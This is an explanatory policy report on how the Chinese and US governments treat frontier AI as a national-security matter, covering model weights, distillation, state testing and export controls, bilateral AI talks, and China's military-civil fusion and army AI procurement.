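# How the Chinese and United States governments treat AI development as a national-security matter

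## What it means for a state to treat AI as a national-security matter

The governments of China and the United States both treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security because it affects a country's ability to defend itself, gather intelligence and keep foreign spies out. Unlike the atomic bomb, which a government programme developed, most leading AI systems in both countries are built by companies with investors and customers. So it matters how closely the state ties these companies to itself, what its security services may demand of them, and what it keeps secret, and China and the United States differ on all three.

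Most of the official concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. RAND, a US research institute, similarly defines them as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development, so a model can lose this status as newer ones surpass it. An AI lab here means a company or institute that trains frontier models. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that hold everything the model has learned. RAND calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the data, computing power and research behind it.

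Some labs keep their weights closed and let customers use the model only through the lab's own service. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), the technology-policy scholar R. David Edelman compared a closed model to eating in a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights, while the leading American labs mostly keep their best models closed.

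### The main actors

In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the direction for the government and the armed forces. The Party and the government bodies it directs are usually called the "party-state". The Ministry of State Security is the main civilian intelligence service and works at home and abroad. The People's Liberation Army is the country's military and answers to the Party. The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and receives the filings that companies must make for public AI services. DeepSeek is a private lab that grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is a private e-commerce and cloud-computing group that makes the Qwen models.

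In the United States, the White House directs federal agencies through executive orders and national security memoranda. The Commerce Department administers export controls, which require government permission before goods, software or technical knowledge reach foreigners. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. The Defense Department, also called the Pentagon, runs the armed forces and buys AI for them. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers foreign intelligence, much of it from human sources. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and defends sensitive government networks. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and looks for foreign spies inside the country. The CIA, the NSA and the intelligence part of the FBI belong to the Intelligence Community,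 the group of US agencies that collect intelligence. Among the labs, OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude and the related Mythos models, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini.

### Why security agencies care about frontier models

The most immediate reason is that these models find flaws in software. Attackers can use a flaw to break into the machines that run the program, unless defenders find and repair it first. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, it showed that the model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried it on, including several major encryption libraries. Those flaws were programming mistakes, but in July 2026 the company reported that Claude could also find mathematical flaws in encryption algorithms themselves. These are worse for defenders because correct programming does not fix a weak algorithm. According to Defense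 One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times, the NSA is experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it spots weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

Intelligence agencies also collect far more material than their staff can read. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the NSA wants AI to help its analysts search large stores of data, and that its cybersecurity chief expects work that now takes days or weeks to go "much faster".

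Military planning is harder to illustrate from public statements. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would stop relying on a single AI provider and would give its forces a range of systems to achieve "true decision superiority" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The phrase, which means roughly that commanders should decide better and faster than their opponents, describes an aim but not how planners use a model day to day.

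A lab with valuable model weights is also a target for theft by foreign intelligence services, whether or not it does any government work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walls off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Anthropic also told investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. These precautions show that the labs take the danger seriously, but are not evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights.

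Public debate often conflates the theft of a model's weights with distillation, in which a lab trains a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of someone else's "teacher" model. Distillation requires only the teacher's answers and produces an imitation of uncertain quality, while stealing the weights gives the thief the model itself. Just Security notes that distillation is often legitimate and that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a given campaign transfers.

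### Four things "a national-security matter" can mean

An official who calls AI a national-security matter may mean that the state uses the technology, protects it from rivals, controls who may build or release it, or keeps knowledge of it secret. Governments often combine these. For instance, Government Executive (2026) reported that the national security memorandum President Trump signed in June 2026 is meant both to speed up military and intelligence use of AI and to protect the systems from foreign theft. But a government can do any one of these without the others, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of all four.

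A state can seek to use AI for national security without controlling its release. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Yet the executive order that gives the NSA a role in testing them creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stressed in its summary, so on paper, at least, developers need no permission to release their models.

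A state can also protect its AI companies without controlling what they build. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) recommends that American labs look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share what they learn. It does not limit what the labs may build.

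Protection can also extend to hardware. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing American AI technology to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Protection of this kind is harder to distinguish from control, because keeping computing hardware from a foreign lab also limits what that lab can build, though it still doesn't restrict domestic labs.

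China controls its AI companies without requiring much secrecy. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes several of the party-state's supervisory tools, including a requirement that companies file and register their models. Officials in Beijing nevertheless accept that DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights that foreigners, including American competitors and the Pentagon, can download.

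A state's controls on AI can even restrict its own use of the technology. When the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's models in June 2026, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

In June 2026, US Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing the results of its tests on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). If the reports were right, the government was keeping what it knew about the models secret without controlling the companies, which remained free to build and sell them.

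The United States government usually keeps information secret by classifying it. Classified information is information that the government owns or controls and that an authorised official has formally restricted. To see it, a person needs both a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a "need to know", meaning that the person's work requires that particular information. Outside a few fields, the best known being nuclear weapons, a private company's discovery does not become classified merely because it is dangerous.

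Companies can keep secrets voluntarily, sometimes in consultation with the government. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They did not say that anyone had classified the work, and the details were kept from the public even though the government owned neither company.

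### How far the state reaches into a company

The aims above do not determine how much of a lab's decision-making the state takes over. The Cairo Review sets out a sequence for the United States: visibility, conditional permission, operational integration and finally ownership. With some care, the sequence can also be applied to China.

Visibility means that officials can find out what a lab is building and what its models can do. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations of models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The June executive order added a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers can decline to hand over a model. However, the NSA also runs a classified benchmark of models'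 hacking ability, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of that assessment and may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, objected that a company can neither see nor contest the test that puts it in the government's category of concern.

With conditional permission, a lab may train, release or sell a model only on terms that officials accept. Those terms might restrict who can use the model or forbid the lab to publish its weights. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and he likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He names neither the models nor his sources, so the claim calls for some caution, but if it is correct, American practice has gone well beyond visibility. He also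 reported that the administration asked labs to pause work that might help break encryption, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. A request that a company can ignore is not yet a permission system, though it is unclear how freely a company can ignore the NSA.

Operational integration begins when the state and the lab depend on each other in daily work. A lab might run classified projects in secure facilities, or receive chips and electricity ahead of other customers. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to assist with cyber operations against China, while there is no evidence of Chinese labs being deeply involved in China's military industry. This comparison is one analyst's judgement and covers only public information. It suggests that the steps need not come in order, because a firm can work closely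 with a spy agency in a country that does not formally license models.

Ownership is the most extreme form of state control. A state might seize a lab outright or hold enough of its shares to direct it, though a small stake would not by itself give the government control of the company. The Trump administration has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Trump showed interest in June 2026 in public stakes in leading AI labs. Soft nationalisation is a less extreme form, in which the state gains more control over a company's decisions but the company stays privately owned. According to the Cairo Review, this is already under way in the United States.

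For China, the same article instead uses the term "state steering". The party-state can already shape a firm's conduct through security reviews, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power, and a takeover might drive away the engineers who make the firm valuable. So the lack of state ownership is weak evidence that a Chinese firm is independent. Later sections place cases on this range, from visibility to ownership, and some cases fit at more than one point.

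### Why a government's attitude is hard to read

Observers must infer a government's attitude to AI from what officials say, what the law permits, what the government funds and what agencies do, and these can conflict. Trump wrote in the June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Ten days later, his administration used export controls against Anthropic. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the order and the June memorandum as a shift towards a more "custodial" stance, even though both call for faster adoption of AI.

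Talk of a "race" with China also needs careful interpretation. Edelman thinks it serves largely to justify policies after the fact in the United States, but drives policy more directly in China. Kyle Chan of Brookings cited estimates that American technology companies would spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing infrastructure in 2027, but this spending mostly reflects what the companies expect to earn and is much weaker evidence of what the US government wants.

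Officials within one government also sometimes take different positions. In August 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. On the same day, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), the White House told developers that its testing programme would leave out open-weight models, which raised the question of how it would check the safety of the technology it was promoting. On 2 December the NSA called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately, while a separate statement that day from the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office denied any "immediate and widespread threat". The two positions are compatible, but Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was.

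Secrecy makes the inference even harder, because the public learns of speeches and statutes long before it learns of conduct. According to VandeHei, the administration and the labs had been discussing the encryption problem in private since the summer. Anyone who judged American policy in October from the published documents would have missed those discussions.

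## What each government says AI is for

Published strategies show what leaders tell their officials to work towards. Chinese strategies mainly describe AI as a way to strengthen the whole economy without loosening the Communist Party's control, while American ones more often describe AI development as a contest for technological leadership.

### China's formula of development and security

In 2014 Xi Jinping introduced the "holistic" concept of national security (总体国家安全观), which extends beyond military and intelligence matters. Official lists of what it covers now include the economy, technology, culture, food, data and AI. The Party regards political security, above all its own hold on power, as the foundation of the rest. Under this concept, a chatbot that repeats forbidden political content and a factory that depends on American chips both count as threats, so a Chinese official who calls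 AI a security matter may not be thinking of the military.

The concept includes the formula "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The Party explains that security is the precondition for development and that development guarantees security. For AI, this means that officials should promote and control the technology at the same time, but the formula doesn't specify which goal should take priority when the two conflict. In one such conflict, a Hangzhou court ruled that a company had illegally dismissed a quality-control supervisor. The company had decided that AI could do most of his work and dismissed him when he refused a lower-paid job. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* sees a tension in such cases between innovation, Xi's top economic priority, and political stability, his top security priority.

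China's AI plans pursue both goals, but most of their detail concerns development. In the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, Xi called for self-reliance, particularly in advanced chips and basic software, and for a focus on applications. He also asked for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. Four months later, the State Council's "AI Plus" policy set targets for the adoption of new AI devices and agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

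The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. In testimony to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) highlighted the priority the plan gives to "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and its call for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls, especially on semiconductors.

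These plans are largely civilian, but Chinese leaders also have military aims for AI, and military-civil fusion connects the two. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection, Qi Haotian writes that Xi has repeatedly urged the armed forces to speed up "intelligentization". The People's Liberation Army is supposed to be basically modern by 2035 and "world-class" by mid-century, and Qi describes AI as important to both targets.

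### American aims before and after Mythos

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024 with three declared aims: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use frontier models for national security, and to shape international rules. It directed intelligence agencies to help protect American labs from foreign theft, and made the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, the labs' main contact for voluntary testing. A companion framework limited the government's own use of AI, such as by barring agencies from taking humans out of the process by which a president decides to use nuclear weapons.

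The White House published Trump's first major AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025 and organised it around faster innovation, more data centres and energy, and leadership abroad. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, the plan likens the coming change to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at once. It also told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, so the break with Biden was smaller than the title suggests. But the administration mostly dropped the idea that safety rules might help the United States to lead, and tended to describe them as an obstacle.

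Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 unsettled this view. According to a contributor to ChinaFile, members of the administration began to say that some regulation might be prudent, and the June executive order on voluntary testing followed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on AI talks with China, described what had happened as "a step change in the power of one large language model". In May he also disclosed that the government was consulting Google and OpenAI about when they would release their next models, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Another probable reason for the shift is that David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar", had moved to an advisory role in March, which left Bessent more room to influence policy.

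Although the administration now also worried about who gets hold of powerful models, it still aimed to stay ahead. When Xi came to Washington in September, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) still described him as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. In November, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports, Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead.

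### Does only one side want general AI?

Many analysts think that the two governments are not even running the same race. On their account, Washington is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Chan defines as AI that can do basically any cognitive task a human can, while Beijing wants ordinary AI in every factory and hospital. The argument has four premises:

1. The leading American labs aim at AGI and spend enormous sums on computing power to reach it.
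2. The US government has adopted that aim.
3. China's leaders want AI used throughout the economy and do not treat AGI as a goal.
4. Chinese labs by and large work towards what their leaders want.

There is little dispute about the American labs. Several were founded to build AGI, and Chan's testimony puts the planned 2026 spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. (Some of that would make commercial sense without AGI.)

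It is much less clear that Washington shares the labs' aim. Its officials talk about a race, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has spoken of an "AI arms race" that the country cannot lose, but a country can race for market share or military advantage without any particular belief about AGI. In the 2025 Action Plan, the White House identified slow adoption by large organisations as the main bottleneck, which is similar to Beijing's view. Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" does not settle the matter either. He dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), so American documents now use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind.

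Chan told the committee that the goal of China's leaders "is not to achieve AGI". On the Brookings podcast he called them "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously but do not organise policy around one decisive invention. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports a similar account from an unnamed expert at a leading Chinese university. The expert said at a meeting in Tokyo that there is some Chinese interest in AGI, but that the idea does not drive Party policy or most investment.

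Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, agrees with Chan that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, but he draws a different conclusion. He thinks China has its own pathway towards AGI, in which the state spreads computing power, data and applications widely and lets general capability accumulate. AGI would then be a foundation for the country's development rather than an end point. If Lu is right, an official document about AI in manufacturing can be part of an AGI strategy without mentioning AGI, so the term's absence is weak evidence that China lacks such a strategy.

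In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, and a month later the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it. These texts are strong evidence that the idea of AGI has entered official policy. They do not show that the leadership wants what OpenAI wants, because the term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which covers ordinary chatbots.

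The case is weakest on the labs. Chan concedes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and called superintelligence the ultimate goal. The labs' behaviour partly fits this talk. According to a ChinaFile contributor who otherwise considers them intellectually dependent on Silicon Valley, all the Chinese labs began to chase coding ability after Anthropic identified coding as the key to AI that improves itself.

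Spending might be better evidence of a government's aims than its statements. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If Beijing believed that AGI would decide the future, it might be expected to close that gap with public funds. It has set up a $138 billion venture capital fund, but the target Chan mentions is embodied AI.

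However, Chinese labs are short of chips as well as money, and Chan attributes their focus on efficiency and adoption partly to the chip shortage. That focus therefore doesn't show whether they would attempt the largest training runs if they had enough computing power. Meanwhile, the state is pursuing what he calls a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to make its own chips. Domestic suppliers took 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. The same chips can run factory software or train a frontier model, so the programme is compatible with either aim. If the shortage ends, China's leaders will be able to choose how to use the computing power, and their choice will be better evidence of what they want from AI.

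Beijing's published plans do not rule out a secret AGI project. Chan lists smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad among the likely reasons Chinese labs have kept up, so some of the relevant hardware is already hard to see. But a very large hidden programme is unlikely at present, because a project on the American scale would need a great deal of electricity and hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which it would have to take from companies that are already short of them. A smaller project inside a lab that openly pursues AGI would be much harder to rule out.

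It is unclear whether China leads in the broad use of AI that it says it wants. CSIS compares three surveys with conflicting results. In a 2024 survey, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found almost no difference between Greater China and North America. Later that year, Microsoft estimated that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 per cent in the United States. China's advantage is much clearer in industrial robots, with about 2 million in use in 2024, against fewer than 400,000 in American factories.

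The contrast therefore best describes published Chinese policy and where American private capital goes. It is a poor description of what the top Chinese labs want, and weak evidence about what either government would do if AGI looked close.

### How each government reads the other

Chinese analysts often see US AI development as a state strategy, while Americans see it as a market. Lu argues that the United States began "systematically laying the groundwork for AGI" in 2016, and that its strategy relies heavily on a few leading companies. As evidence, he cites the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to bring frontier models into national research on energy, materials and other sciences. If the state sets the goal and the companies do the engineering, then close ties between labs and agencies, such as Anthropic's engineers inside the NSA, are part of a national project.

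Some of Lu's evidence does not match the original sources, and the errors make a series of unconnected decisions look like one long plan. He begins with a 2016 report in which Obama's advisers expected general AI to be at least decades away and thought that long-term concerns about it should have little effect on current policy. He also treats Stargate, a data-centre venture, as the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure. But Biden signed that order a week before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, and the partners planned to raise the money themselves.

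The Chinese reading has become more plausible since Mythos, now that US officials discuss release dates with labs. But in June 2026 Washington restricted the maker of Mythos 5, which cut parts of the NSA off from the model. A government in charge of a single AI project is unlikely to have done that. The government and the labs cooperate a good deal, with some coercion, but there is little sign of a common plan.

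American officials often make the opposite simplification, speaking as if Chinese companies and the Chinese state were one customer. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended chip controls by saying it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it". The buyers were companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The committee that heard Chan's testimony titled the hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", although much of the conduct at issue was distillation by individual labs. The strong version of this view is that Chinese labs are effectively state-owned.

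The best evidence for this comes from the chip trade. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, to about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 for each. None had arrived by late that month, and Trump said that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to". Fudan University's analysts reply that American conditions were also to blame. The US government takes a share of the revenue and requires the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing fear tampering and back doors. But the analysts also list "China's regulatory stance" separately from the buyers' willingness to purchase, which amounts to conceding that the party-state can stop a private company from buying hardware it wants.

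Beijing can overrule an AI lab, as the American reading holds, but that falls short of ownership, and there is little evidence that Beijing directs what labs do from day to day. Kulacki's Chinese source described hundreds of small and medium-sized AI companies that compete with one another and need revenue to survive. According to CSIS, about 80 per cent of the competition for government support is local, with cities and provinces backing rival firms. The state also leaves the labs very short of capital, which would be odd if they were simply organs of the state.

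Each side also treats the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that China was interested in guardrails because of that lead. Asia Times reported in July that, according to Chinese state media and commentators, Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The Fudan analysts conclude that the United States had publicly recognised China as a peer for the first time, although Bessent had said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

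Mythos, which made American officials more cautious, gave Chinese officials a more concrete reason to worry and Chinese companies a reason to speed up. Chinese officials asked for access to the model and did not get it, according to ChinaFile. Chinese security contractors admitted that they had no comparable tools, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, argued that whoever first used AI agents to build new systems for both attack and defence would win.

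### What the two governments have agreed

Before 2026, Chinese and US officials held only one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry said afterwards that they had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Bessent more specifically described a "protocol" on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. That goal suits both governments because it restrains neither. China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led a first exchange in New York in September, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* ("Commerce Ministry: China and the US hold first dialogue on AI"). The exchange was part of the two countries' trade negotiations.

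The clearest written commitments come from Xi's visit to Washington later that month. The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, establishes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times contains the same two promises, but with "super intelligence" in place of AI. Neither text defines an incident, requires either government to report one, or restricts any model.

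A channel could still be useful. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in the collection that governments may find it hard to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack, which could be dangerous in a crisis. By November the channel was apparently still being set up. Bessent said in a speech that the two countries were establishing direct lines so that either could warn the other of a serious incident, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) ("US Treasury Secretary: US and China begin new round of AI dialogue").

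The next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, led to a bolder claim with less written evidence. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview he spoke only of "major" military operations, a much narrower promise. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026), mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation. It records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

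Taken literally, Bessent's broader version would also go beyond published American policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders considerable discretion and does not require a person to be involved in every decision.

The two governments had also promised another AI exchange in November (the White House wrote "by" November). It is unclear whether they held one apart from the summit. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described it as scheduled for that month. The article proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Competition continued in the meantime. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department again tightened China's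 access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

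## How China joins companies, universities and the military

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's policy of making civilian firms, universities and technology serve the military, and making the military sector serve civilian needs. It covers both a drone company that starts selling to the army and an arms maker that adapts a military radar for civilian use. The stated goal is an "integrated national strategic system", in which China's leaders plan the country's economic, technological and military strength together.

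### A strategy, not a legal duty

The idea of military-civil fusion is older than Xi. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the term in 2007, and Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains how the emphasis changed. Deng mainly wanted defence companies to help the civilian economy. Xi also wants the army to use civilian technology, and wants outside firms to compete with the state's inefficient arms makers.

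In January 2017 the Politburo created the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission, which Xi heads. Its job is "decision-making, deliberation and coordination" on major questions of fusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese President Xi Jinping to head new commission*. MP-IDSA's *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals* describes its work as top-level design and coordination, so it is a planning body that does not own companies or buy weapons. Universities that want to take part in fusion must reorganise themselves to meet the Party's secrecy requirements and submit to repeated inspections, according to an article from Marine Corps University (2025).

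Chinese leaders now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often, at least in public. In a 2023 speech to military delegates, Xi set out priorities for what officials call "national strategic integration". *National Strategic Integration and Building of China's Strategic Power* (Cheung, 2023) warns that outsiders know little about the policy's ultimate objectives and that its structure is opaque. IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, calls the policy "bigger, bolder, and broader" than military-civil fusion.

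Asia Times reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan does not explicitly mention military-civil fusion, and suggests that Beijing may want to remove an irritant in its relations with Washington. But Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* identifies a section of the plan on the subject, which includes better "green channels" for bringing advanced civilian technology into military use. Searching Chinese documents only for the old term would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the policy had lapsed.

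Fusion is different from state ownership, since the policy may be aimed at a private drone maker, and a state-owned bank may do nothing for the army. It is also broader than ordinary defence contracting, in which an army buys from a willing seller, as the Pentagon does. Fusion includes the state's efforts to make such contracts more common, such as opening military bidding to outsiders, building special industrial parks and writing military needs into civilian plans.

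No general fusion statute requires every Chinese company to work for the military, although people in Washington often claim that fusion creates such a legal obligation. The party-state pursues fusion through plans, investment, subsidies and contracts. Consistent with this, the army advertises for suppliers, who are attracted by subsidies, a better reputation and access to unadvertised contracts with higher profit margins, according to McFaul and colleagues. Many firms have struggled to become suppliers. In 2017 a Chinese centre that promotes fusion projects complained of monopolies and barriers to entry in the defence industry, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China*.

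Other Chinese laws impose duties on firms whether or not they have anything to do with military-civil fusion, including a duty to assist intelligence work. The state can also requisition civilian property in a national mobilisation. A company may also find it unwise to refuse a request even when the law allows it to. Even so, a firm's nationality does not show that it works for the army. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, accepts that Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and covertly passed it to the military. It also notes that the first Trump administration called TikTok an "active" participant in fusion but could produce little evidence of harm to national security.

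### What the army's public contracts show

The People's Liberation Army's own contract notices are the best public evidence of who supplies it with AI. McFaul and colleagues collected notices announcing contract winners between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to identify 2,857 that concerned AI or autonomous technology, a broad category that includes drones, simulators and data systems as well as language models. They found that 1,560 of the 3,789 organisations that bid had won at least one contract.

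They then examined the 338 organisations that had won two or more, counting subsidiaries with their parent where the parent was known. They call a company a "nontraditional vendor" if it does not report being state-owned.

| Type of organisation | Number (share of the 338) | Disclosed value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 (12%) | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
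| Research institutions, mostly universities | 55 (16%) | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 (72%) | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The newer vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned enterprises received about 63 per cent of the disclosed money. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. These figures do not show that private firms now dominate China's military AI. The 72 per cent figure gives a start-up with two small contracts the same weight as a state conglomerate with 90. It also leaves out the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract, which remain unclassified.

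Almost half of the 423 contracts won by research institutions went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that have long worked with the army. Among civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual adversary targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian tracker of Chinese universities' military links rates it "low risk". A foreign university that relies on such ratings to choose its partners could easily miss this kind of work.

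The notices have serious limits. They exclude everything classified, which probably includes much of the most important work. Contracts with a published price total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. Ownership is also hard to establish, and according to the paper, many of the newer vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

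All three groups in the study won between 61 and 63 per cent of the contracts they bid for, but these similar rates may not mean that state firms get no special favour. Each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the losses of a private firm that regularly finished fifth would not be counted. The study also says it is unclear whether fusion policy caused the newer vendors' success. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010, when China's whole technology sector was growing quickly, and some of them might have sold to the army without the policy.

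In a second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 of the army's requests for proposals from the same two years and closely read those about command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. The army wanted software to help commanders make decisions, partly because it sees weaknesses in its officer corps. It also wanted to detect American ships and submarines and to counter American satellites. Other requests were for tools to make and detect deepfakes, and for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

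Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. They also think the army published such explicit requests to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry, which is a plausible explanation for why a secretive military would advertise its needs. The requests are evidence of what some units wanted, but not that anyone delivered a working system. The findings will also be hard to check, because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues do not cite them individually.

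### Other ties between the party-state and companies

Most of the party-state's influence over AI companies comes through ties other than military contracts. These ties give it different powers, and a company can have several of them without working for the military.

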